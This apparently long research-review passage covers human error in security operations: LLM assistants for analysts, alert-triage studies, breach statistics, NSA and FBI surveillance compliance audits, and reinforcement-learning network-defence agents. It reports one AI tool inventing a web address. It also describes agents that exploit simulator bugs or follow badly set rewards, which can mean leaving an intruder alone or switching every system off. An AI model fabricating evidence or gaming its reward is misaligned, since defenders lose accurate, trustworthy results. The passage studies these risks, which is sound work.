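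Banstola and colleagues find the analysts' behaviour reassuring about overtrust. They describe one attentive analyst who asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the Companion had made it up. But the analysts were using an unofficial tool at their own risk, and the researchers wonder what would happen if management approved it. Near the end of the study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

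### How much time it saved

The researchers timed each ticket from the moment the analyst loaded it until the analyst closed it. They had no such record for manual work, so they compared the result with what analysts had told them before the Companion arrived. Three analysts closed enough tickets to compare:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Earlier estimate for manual work | Later estimate of the saving |
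|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | Half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if novel | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

Banstola and colleagues estimate the time saving at 30% to 50%. For A5, that estimate depends on the analyst's own impression, because 20.6 minutes is faster than manual work only if most of those tickets were complex. The recorded times also include interruptions, which makes the Companion look slower than it was. However, the analysts' own estimates of the saving may be too high, as the novices' were in Microsoft's Copilot trial.

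In the user study by Li and colleagues, half of the practitioners estimated that the new tool saved them more than ten minutes per investigation.

A2 also said that the Companion left more time to investigate a ticket in depth. If that is typical, closing times would not reflect some of the benefit, because analysts would spend the time they saved on the same ticket.

### When the first version fails

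The Companion had an easier start than many tools because its builders had already done the job. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) describe a more difficult start in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*. Two doctoral researchers worked remotely with the security staff of a multinational company for six months and built language-model tools with them. The 18 participants included analysts, managers and members of neighbouring teams.

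One tool wrote search queries for the company's logs. The researchers gave it examples from the security vendor's website, plus one they had written after investigating an alert about failed logins. Queries that didn't draw on the researchers' own example were noticeably worse. The tool couldn't read the alert itself, so it filled in generic or invented values. Analysts found it disrupted their work.

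The researchers added a separate box for pasting in logs, and the head of the centre told analysts to contribute examples from their own cases. Analysts then used the tool more often, although the instruction may partly explain the increase. A tool for finding machines that had stopped reporting to the security system did less well. It needed automatic access to internal data, which the company's AI governance team hadn't approved, so analysts had to keep entering the data by hand.

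Analysts in this centre lost time mainly by moving between disconnected systems, as they did at the university. Two researchers, Daniel Lende and Xinming Ou, worked on both studies, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate research teams. Still, a faster classifier would not have reduced the time that analysts at either centre spent moving between systems.

### What analysts ask a language model

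For *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) read 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The researchers had no tool of their own to promote. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, and had volunteered for the pilot. More than half did front-line triage. The analysts were based in Ireland and Canada, according to SC Media UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*.

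According to Ndichu and colleagues' summary of the results, about 31% of the questions were about what a command did, and 22% were requests for help with wording. An analyst might paste in a long, obscure command from an alert and ask for an explanation in plain English. Analysts mostly used the model to make sense of evidence and reached the verdict themselves. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, led the research, and its *AI cybersecurity study* adds that analysts preferred to get evidence and context for their own decisions.

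The study's set-up made it likely that analysts would decide for themselves whether an attack was under way. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems or to the internet, and the rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It therefore lacked information needed for that decision, such as who owned a machine and what the machine had done the day before. The study can't show that analysts would still decide for themselves if the model had all the information they have.

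Usage was also modest, at about seven questions per analyst per month, and a few enthusiasts asked a large share of them. Use grew over the ten months, but mainly among those enthusiasts.

### How often analysts are right without help

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested how often analysts err on real alerts at a security centre in German-speaking Europe. They gave 12 of the centre's analysts six cases from its records, with the usual tools and half an hour for all six. The analysts had to decide whether each case was a true or a false alarm and explain why. They could not use AI, which wasn't part of the centre's normal work.

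The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right, or 83%. Four of the six cases were false alarms, though, so answering "false alarm" every time would have scored 67%. In a real queue, where perhaps one alert in a hundred matters, the same approach would score 99%. The results for real threats are therefore more informative than the overall score. Of the 24 decisions on the two real threats, the analysts got 19 right, got four wrong and left one blank.

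Three of the four errors concerned a computer inside the network that had tried to contact an attacker's control server. The security software had blocked the connection. One of the weakest participants justified a verdict in the exercise by saying "action was prevented, it is OK". That is reasonable when a firewall stops an attack from outside, but a computer inside the network that tries to contact an attacker's server may already be infected, even if the connection is blocked.

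Only 22 of the 72 answers combined the right decision with a sound explanation. In one case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed an alert about a software developer's traffic, but only one of them could say what had caused it. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that analysts often rely on intuition. The analysts had five minutes per alert, so some may have understood more than they wrote down. But analysts who dismiss alerts because the activity feels normal will probably also dismiss attacks that resemble normal activity.

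Participants often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's list of devices, and they hadn't found it. A tool like the Companion might well reduce this kind of error, since it does the lookups every time. More confident or experienced participants did not give better explanations, although with only 12 people this finding is tentative.

The researchers counted a case about Windows connection checks as a false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm, because the machine involved should never have sent that traffic. If the footnote is correct, the share of right decisions falls to 75%.

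### False alarms, fatigue and burnout

Before language models, research on analysts' errors concentrated on false alarms. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners and surveyed 20, who confirmed that their tools raised very many false alarms. According to Ndichu and colleagues, who draw on this work, analysts cope with a stream of poor alerts by writing rules that hide whole categories, skimming for high severity scores, or trusting the tool's score too much. Each habit saves time but makes it easier for an attacker to go unnoticed. Alahmadi and colleagues wanted alarms that analysts could interpret, partly to reduce burnout.

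In an industry survey from the same year, the *Cloud Security Alert Fatigue Report*, 62% of respondents said that alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover, and 79% had more than 500 cloud security alerts open each day, according to Security Magazine. The turnover figure reflects respondents' opinions about why colleagues left, so it doesn't measure the share of departures caused by alert fatigue.

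Turnover could also cause errors. The analysts knew that students on a university network often run tunnels, but this wasn't recorded in any system the Companion could search. When an experienced analyst leaves, that sort of knowledge is lost, and the replacement either escalates harmless alerts or learns to close them by copying others. There is less evidence than one might expect that tired analysts make worse decisions. Ndichu and colleagues mainly cite analysts' own perceptions, and none of the studies described here measured accuracy at the start and end of a shift.

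Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) conducted 18 interviews with analysts and managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. The interviewees did not regard false positives as a main problem, which seems to contradict the findings above. They complained more about disagreements within the organisation, such as when managers cared about performance figures while analysts wanted usable tools.

Part of the conflict may arise because, as Moosmann and colleagues point out, researchers don't agree on what a false alarm is. If a company's own scheduled security scan sets off an alert, some call the alert false because there was no attack, and others call it true because the detector noticed a scan. Two centres with identical queues could therefore report very different false alarm rates.

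False alarms can also be numerous without being much of a burden. All 12 analysts in the European exercise correctly dismissed the alert about a scheduled scan, most of them after checking that the source was the company's own scanner. A hundred such alerts may annoy an analyst less than one ambiguous alert that takes an hour. But managers who judge staff by the number of tickets closed can make a tolerable number of false alarms exhausting, in which case Kokulu and colleagues and Alahmadi and colleagues may have heard about different aspects of the same problem. Their samples are also small, so they may simply have studied different kinds of centre.

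### The fear of missed attacks

Language models have changed what practitioners worry about. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, for an average of 79 minutes each. Only seven were analysts, and the others were engineers, managers, security chiefs and *red teamers*, who test defences by attacking them. All 25 had used language models, so the sample leaves out people who had avoided them.

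The interviewees were happy to let a model do repetitive writing, such as incident reports, but most did not want it making core security decisions. One described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because a large encrypted transfer at night looks much the same in both cases. Yet the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees already used a model to sort alerts about accounts that sign in from two distant places without enough time to travel between them.

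When the researchers presented five risks of language models, interviewees generally rated over-reliance highest. They blamed people more than software, saying that tired or hurried analysts accept an answer as a shortcut and inexperienced ones can't see what is wrong with it. One manager predicted that because the tool works well, someone might skip a review, then skip it again, until the model was making decisions without anyone having noticed the change. A few interviewees admitted that they already didn't always check a model's output. The true number may be higher, because security workers have good reason not to admit this.

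Most interviewees wanted models to err on the side of raising alarms and leave the final check to people. This is understandable, since a missed attack usually does far more harm than a wasted quarter of an hour. But it would refill the queue with false alarms, and the interviewees had named heavy workloads as one reason why analysts stop checking. Nearly all of them mentioned letting a model consult the organisation's own documents as a protection against invented answers, but only one did it.

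Nobody can yet check this fear of missed attacks against the centres' own records. The ticketing system records wrongly closed alerts the same way as correctly closed ones, and it has no entry for an attack that raised no alert. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets. That would catch attacks the first analyst wrongly dismissed, provided the logs still held the evidence.

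## Audits and breach records of operator error

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the telecoms company Verizon, found a "human element" in 62% of the more than 22,000 breaches it covers, up from 60% a year earlier. The report pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers, and defines a breach as an incident in which someone without authority definitely obtained data. People who argue for automation often say that humans cause most security breaches, and they usually cite Verizon's figure. But the figure counts breaches that involved people, whether or not people caused them, and few of those people were security operators.

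### What the human element includes

The 68% figure in Verizon's 2024 report covered insiders' errors and people who fell for a deception such as phishing, but not insiders who meant harm, according to Security Magazine's *Verizon 2024 Data Breach Report shows the risk of the human element* (2024). The security company DomainTools reproduces a finer breakdown from the 2025 report, when the total was 60%:

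| Part of the human element | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Use of stolen credentials | 32% |
| Deception of a user | 23% |
| Error | 14% |
| A user running malicious software | 7% |

The shares add up to more than 60% because one breach can involve several of these. Errors appear in 14% of breaches, less than a quarter of the 60% that people quote. Stolen credentials, the largest share, are a doubtful measure of human failure because an employee may have given the password to a phisher, or another company may have leaked it.

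Most of the recorded errors are not the kind that a security operations centre makes. In healthcare, where errors are a chronic problem, Becker's Hospital Review reports that the most common in the 2026 data were sending data to the wrong recipient, losing a device or document, and leaving a system open by misconfiguring it. An administrator might well be responsible for the misconfiguration, but faster alert handling would not stop a clinic from emailing a patient's records to the wrong person.

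Verizon also sorts breaches by their overall pattern, and the share under "Miscellaneous Errors" fell from 25% in the 2024 report to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. The share fell partly because the total number of breaches in the data roughly doubled. The number of error breaches also seems to have fallen, from about 2,700 to 1,800, though a change in who contributes cases could explain that.

The figure also leaves out much of what operators get wrong. At the federal agency that attackers entered through GeoServer, nobody was tricked, and the alert that nobody saw fits none of the four categories above. Verizon would probably count that breach, and those that result from slow patching, among the 38% with no human element. Attackers got into 31% of the breached organisations by exploiting a software flaw, the most common route. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists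 as already exploited, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon also found that the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix, so operators may have been overloaded rather than careless.

### The NSA's audit of early 2012

Audits of intelligence agencies are more useful for studying operator error, because the auditors record what each operator did and why it broke a rule. The audits can show which errors operators make and what has reduced them. They do not measure slow responses, and because they do not test machine learning, they cannot show whether software would make fewer errors.

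In May 2012 the compliance office of the National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications for the US government, reported on the first three months of that year. Edward Snowden leaked the memorandum in 2013. It is now a historical document, but the government still keeps most of the equivalent counts secret. The memorandum, NSA (2012), lists 865 incidents, of which 195 fell under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the rest under a presidential order on surveillance abroad. The office gave causes for three overlapping groups:

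| Incidents | Total | Operator error | System error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the surveillance statute | 195 | 123 (63%) | 72 |
| Database queries, under either authority | 115 | 114 (99%) | 1 |
| In the largest directorate | 772 | 230 (30%) | 542 |

The 99% and 30% figures for operator error are both correct, but they differ because the groups contain different kinds of incident. Someone could quote the higher figure to blame operators or the lower one to defend them.

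*Roaming* accounted for 586 of the 865 incidents in the largest directorate. If the agency is lawfully following a foreigner's phone abroad and the foreigner flies to New York without warning, collection that was legal at take-off becomes an incident when the phone connects to an American network. The agency's software could not send travel data to analysts in real time, so the office recorded such incidents as system errors and considered them largely unpreventable.

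Of the directorate's 542 system errors, 541 were limitations of this sort. If the office had not counted them, operator error would have accounted for 230 of 231 incidents, or more than 99% instead of 30%, with no change in what operators did. Queries rarely depend on where a phone is, and operators write them, so nearly everything that goes wrong with a query is counted as operator error.

The 63% figure can move just as far the other way. The office attributed 60 of those 123 operator errors to "resources", meaning that the operator had poor information or too much work, and three to training. A different auditor could reasonably blame the organisation for these. That would leave 39 cases in which someone didn't follow the standard procedure and 21 that the office called human error, and the operators' share would fall to 31%.

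The memorandum's overview misleadingly states that most incidents were database queries that went wrong through human error. Queries made up only 115 of the 865 incidents, or 13%. A manager who read only the overview might have trained everyone to write queries, when two-thirds of the incidents came from travelling phones.

None of these figures is an error rate, because the memorandum doesn't give the number of queries analysts ran or phones they followed. Incidents also vary greatly in size. In one, the agency found about 3,000 files of phone records on a server, including some it should have deleted after five years.

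### What went wrong in the queries

The 115 query incidents are the closest thing in the public record to a list of ordinary operator errors:

| Recorded cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Search too broad | 55 |
| Typing error | 17 |
| Standard procedure not followed | 13 |
| Insufficient training | 9 |
| Poor information or too much work | 7 |
| Wrong logical operator | 6 |
| Technique understood but not applied | 4 |
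| Unfamiliar tool | 2 |
| Wrong option selected | 1 |
| Fault in the tool | 1 |

A search is too broad when it lacks limits that would exclude irrelevant people. For example, an analyst might search for a common surname without restricting the results to one country, and receive strangers' messages. Using the wrong logical operator has a similar effect. If the analyst joins a name and a city with *or* instead of *and*, the search returns every message that contains either one, instead of only those that contain both.

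Working faster would not have prevented these errors, and might have caused more of them. Many look like errors a simple fixed rule could catch before the search runs, for example by warning the analyst that a query has no country or date limit. Machine learning might help with subtler cases, such as a search that is unusually broad for the kind of investigation, but it would need reliable examples of good and bad queries to learn from.

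Automated alerts discovered 553 of the 865 incidents (64%). Of those 553, 444 came from the registers in which mobile networks record visiting phones, and from similar tools. This is evidence that software can find violations, but mainly those that depend on a phone's location. Human auditors found 70 of the 115 query incidents. A record can show whether a phone is in the United States, but someone has to know what an analyst was looking for to judge whether a search was too broad.

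The number of recorded incidents also depends on how closely an agency checks for them. If it improved its travel alerts, it would discover more roaming and its record would appear to worsen. The total rose 11% from the previous quarter, and the office thought much of the rise was due to Chinese travellers visiting family at the Lunar New Year. Recorded incidents in the agency's tapping of international cables rose from seven to 27 because the office had changed how it counted them.

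The NSA did record one kind of delay, with operators late to stop collecting in 19 of the 195 incidents under the statute. In 15 of these, they had stopped collection on some of a target's phones or accounts but overlooked others. An automatic list of everything linked to the target could prevent such oversights, but a faster analyst might still make them.

### The FBI's queries under Section 702

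The more recent evidence is mostly about the FBI, which could search part of what the NSA collected from foreigners under Section 702. These searches are sensitive when they use an American's name or number, because the collection includes Americans' messages to foreign targets. ("American" here includes permanent residents and US companies.) Under what officials call the *query standard*, an operator must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the query will find some, and design the query to return little else.

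The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) examines the FBI's record. From about 2016, the department's lawyers found more and more violations and traced many of them to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard for queries. In 2018 the court that oversees the programme ruled that the FBI's procedures, as applied, broke both the statute and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Large numbers of violations continued in 2020 and 2021.

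Compliance had improved by late 2022. The Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published the results in the *29th Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2025). Reviewers examined a sample of 50,018 FBI queries and found that 521, or 1.04%, failed the standard. In most of these, the operator had no specific facts linking the person or search term to the kind of information in the collection. Just under half of the 521 queries concerned Americans.

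Operators must mark whether a search term identifies an American, and the reviewers recorded another 1,867 queries that met the standard but had the wrong label. Counting these, almost 5% of the queries broke some rule. Most of the wrong labels were harmless, because operators had marked FBI file numbers and similar terms as American, which gave them protection they didn't need. But about 390 queries labelled an American as a foreigner.

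Congress tightened the rules in April 2024, and officials have published several compliance rates since then. Two appear in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), one of them taken from the inspector general. A third is in an official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. They are easy to confuse with the 2022 figure:

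| Source | Period | Queries covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI | Reported June to November 2022 | A sample, about Americans and foreigners | 98.96% met the query standard |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | April to November 2024 | Those the FBI identified as about Americans | 98.5% followed the query rules |
| DOJ OIG | April 2024 to April 2025 | All those the FBI identified as about Americans | 98.66% followed every rule; 99.3% met the query standard |
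| *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* | After the 2024 reform | Those the FBI identified as about Americans and the Justice Department reviewed | 98.9% complied |

The first row does not account for wrong labels and includes queries about foreigners, so its best match is the 99.3% in the third row. That comparison suggests the FBI improved slightly, although comparing the first row with the second would make it look slightly worse. The oversight board's staff warn against precise comparisons because earlier reviews covered only some offices.

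The number of queries changed far more than the compliance rate. The FBI used 119,383 search terms about Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. If the error rate had stayed the same from 2022 to 2024, violations would have fallen by about 95%. The number of search terms rose by about a third in 2025, to 7,413, according to an FBI letter quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). At the inspector general's compliance rate of 98.66%, 7,413 queries would include about 100 violations.

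### What the rates leave out

All three later rates cover only queries that the FBI identified as being about Americans. If an operator wrongly labels an American as a foreigner, the query skips both the required approval and the full audit, and reviewers may find it only if it falls in a sample. In 2022, 0.78% of the queries reviewed were mislabeled this way. At that rate, 100,000 queries would include 780 mislabeled ones, far more than the roughly 100 violations implied by the published rate. Nobody would have checked these queries beforehand, but they would not necessarily be improper, since the mislabeled queries in the 2022 sample had met the query standard.

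Starting in 2014, an FBI system let operators filter the results of a query by participant, so they could pick out one person's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a new query, so it required no reason or approval and did not record each use. In February 2025 the Justice Department decided that using the filter counted as a new query, and the FBI switched it off until it could record each use and apply the usual rules for queries.

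The oversight board's staff consider the privacy risk minimal because the filter almost always showed a subset of what the operator had already retrieved. The Justice Department likewise thought that most of the filtered searches would have met the standard if the original query did. But selecting one American's messages from a thousand opened messages to or from a foreign target is something the rules on Americans were written to control. Investigators found no sign that anyone had used the filter for a prohibited search, but they can't count how often operators used it, so no published rate includes its earlier use.

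The board's staff wrote the report when the board had only one member, and the board never voted on it, which limits the report's authority.

### One decision, thousands of violations

The FBI's *batch job* tool runs many queries as one action with one justification. If agents find a terrorist's phone with fifty contacts, for instance, an analyst can search for all of them at once instead of typing in each number. The justification has to hold for every number. If two of the fifty fail the standard, reviewers count all fifty queries as violations.

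Between 2019 and 2021, Justice Department reviewers found tens of thousands of improper queries that came from batch jobs. The total is far larger than the number of people who made mistakes, because a few people each made one wrong decision and the software repeated it. The reviewers' counting method also inflates the total. In the example above, 48 of the 50 violations were searches that would have been proper by themselves.

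One operator's misunderstanding can distort the error rate for a whole organisation. The FBI's overall rate of query violations was 5.29% from December 2023 to May 2024, but it would have been 1.61% without a single analyst's errors. Similarly, ODNI explains that most of the NSA's errors in choosing surveillance targets in the second half of 2022 came from one office that had misunderstood part of the procedures.

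Batch jobs involve no machine learning, but they show that a tool that saves a great deal of work can also multiply the consequences of each error, just as happens when security software isolates 200 computers because of one false alarm. An operator had approved every one of those searches only in the sense of pressing the button, and nobody had checked whether the reason held for each item.

In June 2021 the FBI began to require a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 queries or more, and in September 2023 it extended the requirement to all batches. Since then, reviewers have found only a few improper queries in batch jobs, usually because the lawyer and the operator had misunderstood each other. This is the most convincing result among the FBI's reforms, and it lasted even as batch queries rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025. The delay is modest relative to the work saved, because one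 approval covers the whole batch.

### What changed operators' behaviour

The FBI made several other changes at around the same time, which makes it hard to say how much each one contributed.

The simplest fix, changing a default setting, did not require operators to be more careful. FBI operators often search several collections at once, and until June 2021 the main systems included Section 702 data unless the operator excluded it. As a result, many operators searched it without meaning to. The FBI reversed the setting over that summer, so operators now have to choose to include the data.

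Staff at the oversight board reported that queries about Americans fell 93% after the change, from about 3.17 million in the first six months of 2021 to about 223,000 in the last six. But according to a footnote, nearly all the earlier queries came from a few huge batch jobs run by one user, who was looking for potential victims of Russian attempts to break into critical infrastructure. Most of the drop therefore came from the end of that user's project, though the new default may still have been very effective.

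The FBI also changed how operators justify their queries. They used to pick a reason from a menu. From late 2021 they had to write one before reading an American's messages, and since September 2023 they have had to write it before running the query. Writing a reason takes more thought than choosing a plausible one from a menu, and it gives an auditor something to check.

Since April 2024 the law has required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every query about an American in advance, except in emergencies. The FBI's deputy director must approve queries about politicians and journalists. Queries about political, media and religious figures and groups still rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI suggested that it had greater operational need and that staff had become more familiar with the rules, but it had not studied the reasons for the rise.

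The FBI made training annual in 2022, and operators who don't complete it lose access to the data. Previously, the FBI required a refresher only when the procedures changed or after a violation. It also began suspending access for operators who negligently ran improper queries, and managers' bonuses now depend partly on their offices' compliance.

According to the DOJ OIG, most of the remaining violations are administrative errors such as typing mistakes. This is what one would expect if training had corrected misunderstandings of the query standard, since training can't prevent such errors. The OIG interviewed 26 people, and several attributed the improvement partly to the reforms. They were in a good position to know, but many of them also ran or supervised the system they were judging. There was no comparison group of offices without the reforms, and the OIG considered one year too short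 to conclude that the problem was over.

Software could probably prevent more of the remaining errors. Many witnesses complained that the main query system's limitations made violations harder to avoid. But a government study concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce near-real-time compliance monitoring within a year. The FBI improved by changing screens, rules and supervision, without any system that learns from past queries.

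### The searches nobody ran

Each extra step also discourages proper searches. Justice Department officials suggested that operators were avoiding queries because of the long form, the frequent audits and the fear of punishment for a simple mistake. There was anecdotal evidence that some were reading the data by hand instead. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that operators were not running queries that could reveal a threat.

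Nobody has measured how many useful searches the requirement to write a reason has prevented, and the witnesses who raised the concern belong to organisations that want easier access. But the effect is plausible. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to type a correction rejected fewer of an AI's suggestions, including fewer of the wrong ones. Having to write a reason makes important searches more trouble as well as careless ones.

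A compliance audit counts improper queries among those that operators ran, so it would not reveal the loss from searches they didn't run. An office that stopped searching altogether would have a perfect record. Similarly, if a security operations centre judges its analysts only by how few harmless machines they disconnect, an analyst who never disconnects any machine would have a perfect record.

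### Objections to the rules and to the secrecy

Many critics object to what the rules allow, so a compliance rate of 99% does not address their concern. India McKinney of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the law's lapse in June. In *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, McKinney (2026) complains that the programme routinely sweeps up Americans' emails, messages and calls. Another member of the group argues on Techdirt that the FBI can read the American side of a conversation without a warrant, and that those affected have very few ways to find out. Goitein (2026), in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, likewise argues that the law has let the government evade privacy protections. If a warrant ought to be necessary, a search without one can be wrong even when it follows every existing rule, and an audit of compliance with those rules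 will not count it as a violation.

Defenders reply that the programme may target only foreigners abroad, and that the appeals courts that have considered the question have upheld this incidental collection of Americans' messages without a warrant. The FBI also sees only a small part of the collection, from about 3% of the targets. These points answer the claim that the programme is mass surveillance of Americans, but they do not settle whether the FBI should need a judge's permission to search what it has for a particular American.

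Outsiders also can't check most of the figures. In October 2025 a Washington think tank sued the Justice Department for refusing to release records of an FBI audit of its compliance with Section 702 (Dreid, 2025, *DC Think Tank Says It Wants FBI FISA Compliance Docs*). Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a query can reveal whom the FBI suspects. But the government could release counts of each type of violation without naming anyone, much like those in the leaked NSA memorandum.

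Counts that depend on staff reporting their own violations may be too low. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, examined a different FBI activity, the preliminary inquiries the FBI calls assessments. GAO (2026) found that the FBI relied on staff to report their own violations, and that the FBI itself thought this probably produced an undercount. The full audit of queries about Americans is much better in this respect because reviewers work from the system's logs.

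### Serious errors in the United Kingdom

Whether an error harmed someone matters more under British law. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how police and intelligence agencies use surveillance powers, and the agencies must report their errors. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an error is *serious* only if it caused a person significant prejudice or harm. A breach of the person's human rights is not enough by itself. The Commissioner must inform the person affected if the Commissioner considers the error serious and disclosure to be in the public interest.

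The Commissioner's annual reports describe how small these errors can be. In a typical case, investigators ask an internet provider which customer was using an IP address at a given time. Providers reassign these addresses between customers, so a wrong digit, or a time converted from the wrong time zone, can identify an unconnected household. Police have searched the homes of innocent people, and arrested some of them, because of errors like these.

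The NSA's auditors would record such a slip as a typing error, alongside others that affected nobody. In the FBI's 2022 figures, it would count the same as a file number that an operator had mistakenly marked as American. The British definition separates these cases, but harm can be counted only if someone discovers it. People usually demand an explanation when the police break down their door, but they have no reason to ask for one when an analyst reads their messages by mistake.

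## Simulated networks and wargames

Records of operator error don't show whether a machine would have made better decisions. Few organisations would let an untested program disconnect their servers to find out, so researchers build artificial networks and attack those. Military planners use wargames for a similar reason, since they can't start a crisis between nuclear powers to see whether automation makes it worse.

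### How a defending agent learns

Most programs that defend simulated networks learn by *reinforcement learning*. The program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a number called the *reward* after each one, and gradually comes to favour actions that earn higher rewards. In the training loop described in *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), the agent observes the network and chooses an action. A simulator works out the result, including the attacker's next move, and returns a reward and a new observation. After thousands of these steps, the training program adjusts the agent's neural network to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and the loop continues.

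In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained an agent to defend eight machines: two public web servers, a time server, a database, an internal web server and three workstations. Every five seconds, the agent receives a short description of each machine, including the number of new alerts, whether the machine is running and whether anything has set off a trap. The agent cannot directly observe whether an intruder controls a machine. It can isolate a machine, reboot it, log its activity in more detail, plant a decoy or do nothing. The reward falls when the attacker breaks into a machine, gains full control of it or steals data, and when the agent cuts off people who are working.

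The attacker is a script that has six possible actions, such as scanning for weaknesses and copying data, and does not learn from the defender. One version leaves a machine as soon as anything looks like a decoy, and the other continues if the potential gain seems worth the risk.

Agents need a lot of practice. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) gives a typical figure of 500,000 training steps, or 2,500 games of 200 steps each. At five seconds a step, that would take 29 days of continuous attack on a running network, so most researchers use a fast simulator. Du and Kiekintveld trained their agent on real software in three days, enough time for about 52,000 steps, by having it also practise on a model of the network that it had built from experience.

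### When isolating a server costs more than the attack

Du and Kiekintveld describe an episode in which an intruder exploits a flaw in one of the public web servers. The agent sees one extra alert, which looks like any other malformed request from that morning. If the agent does nothing, the intruder guesses a weak password on the time server, takes full control of it, finds the database password there and copies the database. Isolating the web server immediately would prevent this but also disconnect everyone using the website.

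To see how the reward settles the matter, suppose the alert arrives at step 10 of a 100-step episode. The designers charge 5 points for the break-in at the time server, 15 for full control of it and 50 for the stolen data. These charges are invented. Doing nothing costs 70 points, and isolating the web server costs a fixed charge for each of the 90 remaining steps:

| Charge per step while the website is down | Cost of isolating | Cost of doing nothing | Better choice |
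|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 70 | Isolate |
| 0.5 | 45 | 70 | Isolate |
| 1 | 90 | 70 | Do nothing |

When the penalty for disrupting the website is highest, an agent that has learned its task perfectly will let the intruder take the database. It does so because the designers, perhaps without realising it, valued the website more than the data.

The alert may also be false. If the probability that it is real is p, the average penalty for doing nothing is 70 × p. With a charge of 0.5 per step, isolating the server is better only when p is above 64%, and with a charge of 0.1, when p is above 13%. This resembles the earlier rule for weighing delay against a wrong action, except that here the outage counts against the agent even when the attack is real. The agent learns roughly this behaviour through trial and error, without doing the calculation, so an operator who wants to know why it left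 a server running has to look at the charges as well as the alert.

Leaving out one of the penalties used to train an agent can be worse than setting it at the wrong level. Lohn and colleagues point out that an agent told only to keep malware off every system might do so by switching every system off.

### The CAGE challenges

Researchers compare agents mainly through the CAGE challenges, public competitions that use an Australian simulator called CybORG. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two involved a small company network and the third a network of drones. In the fourth, CAGE 4, a team of agents defends a larger company network. In the results below, scores closer to zero are better.

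*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a winning agent from the series averaged a score of −8.09 over 100 steps against one scripted attacker and −4.58 against the other. The agent loses 10 points for each step in which the operational server is compromised, so the paper concludes that, on average, the server was never compromised. But an average can hide failures, since an attacker who held the server for five steps in one game out of ten would lower it by only 5 points.

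*Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the winner of the first challenge had trained one agent for each of the two attackers, and a third to choose between the first two. Real defenders don't get to train against the exact intruder they will face. The paper also reproduces the organisers' three simple baselines: a rule that only restored machines, an agent that acted at random and one that did nothing. A trained agent clearly beat all three.

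Some of the strategies agents learned may have depended on flaws in the simulator. *CybORG++* (2024) reports many bugs in the version used for the second challenge and says they probably influenced agents' strategies. In one case, the simulator treated a decoy for one program as a decoy for another. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that an agent that exploits such quirks can score very well in the simulator but behave unpredictably on a real network.

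### What was missing in 2023

Lohn and colleagues wrote a report for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security and a Georgetown University research centre that shows how small the field's simulations and models still were. The second CAGE challenge had 13 computers, which the simulator treated as black boxes that were either clean or infected to some degree. The defender had 158 possible actions, but the winning agent considered only 36. Its neural networks had 20,938 adjustable numbers in total, compared with 8.2 million for the program that mastered the board game Go.

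The winning agent took about a millisecond to choose an action, so speed wasn't the obstacle. Agents were closely fitted to their training network and struggled if the attacker's tactics or the simulated network changed slightly. Because the number of inputs was fixed, nobody had a clear way to add a computer to an agent's network after training. Lohn and colleagues found no such system in operational use and expected none for years.

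They also doubted that everything needed to happen at machine speed. Copying large files takes time, and attackers may move slowly to avoid detection, so people can still make some decisions.

### What a CAGE 4 score measures

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audited KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two agents that researchers now use as reference points. The audit closely reproduced their published scores of −193.68 and −129.53, but it was less clear what the scores meant.

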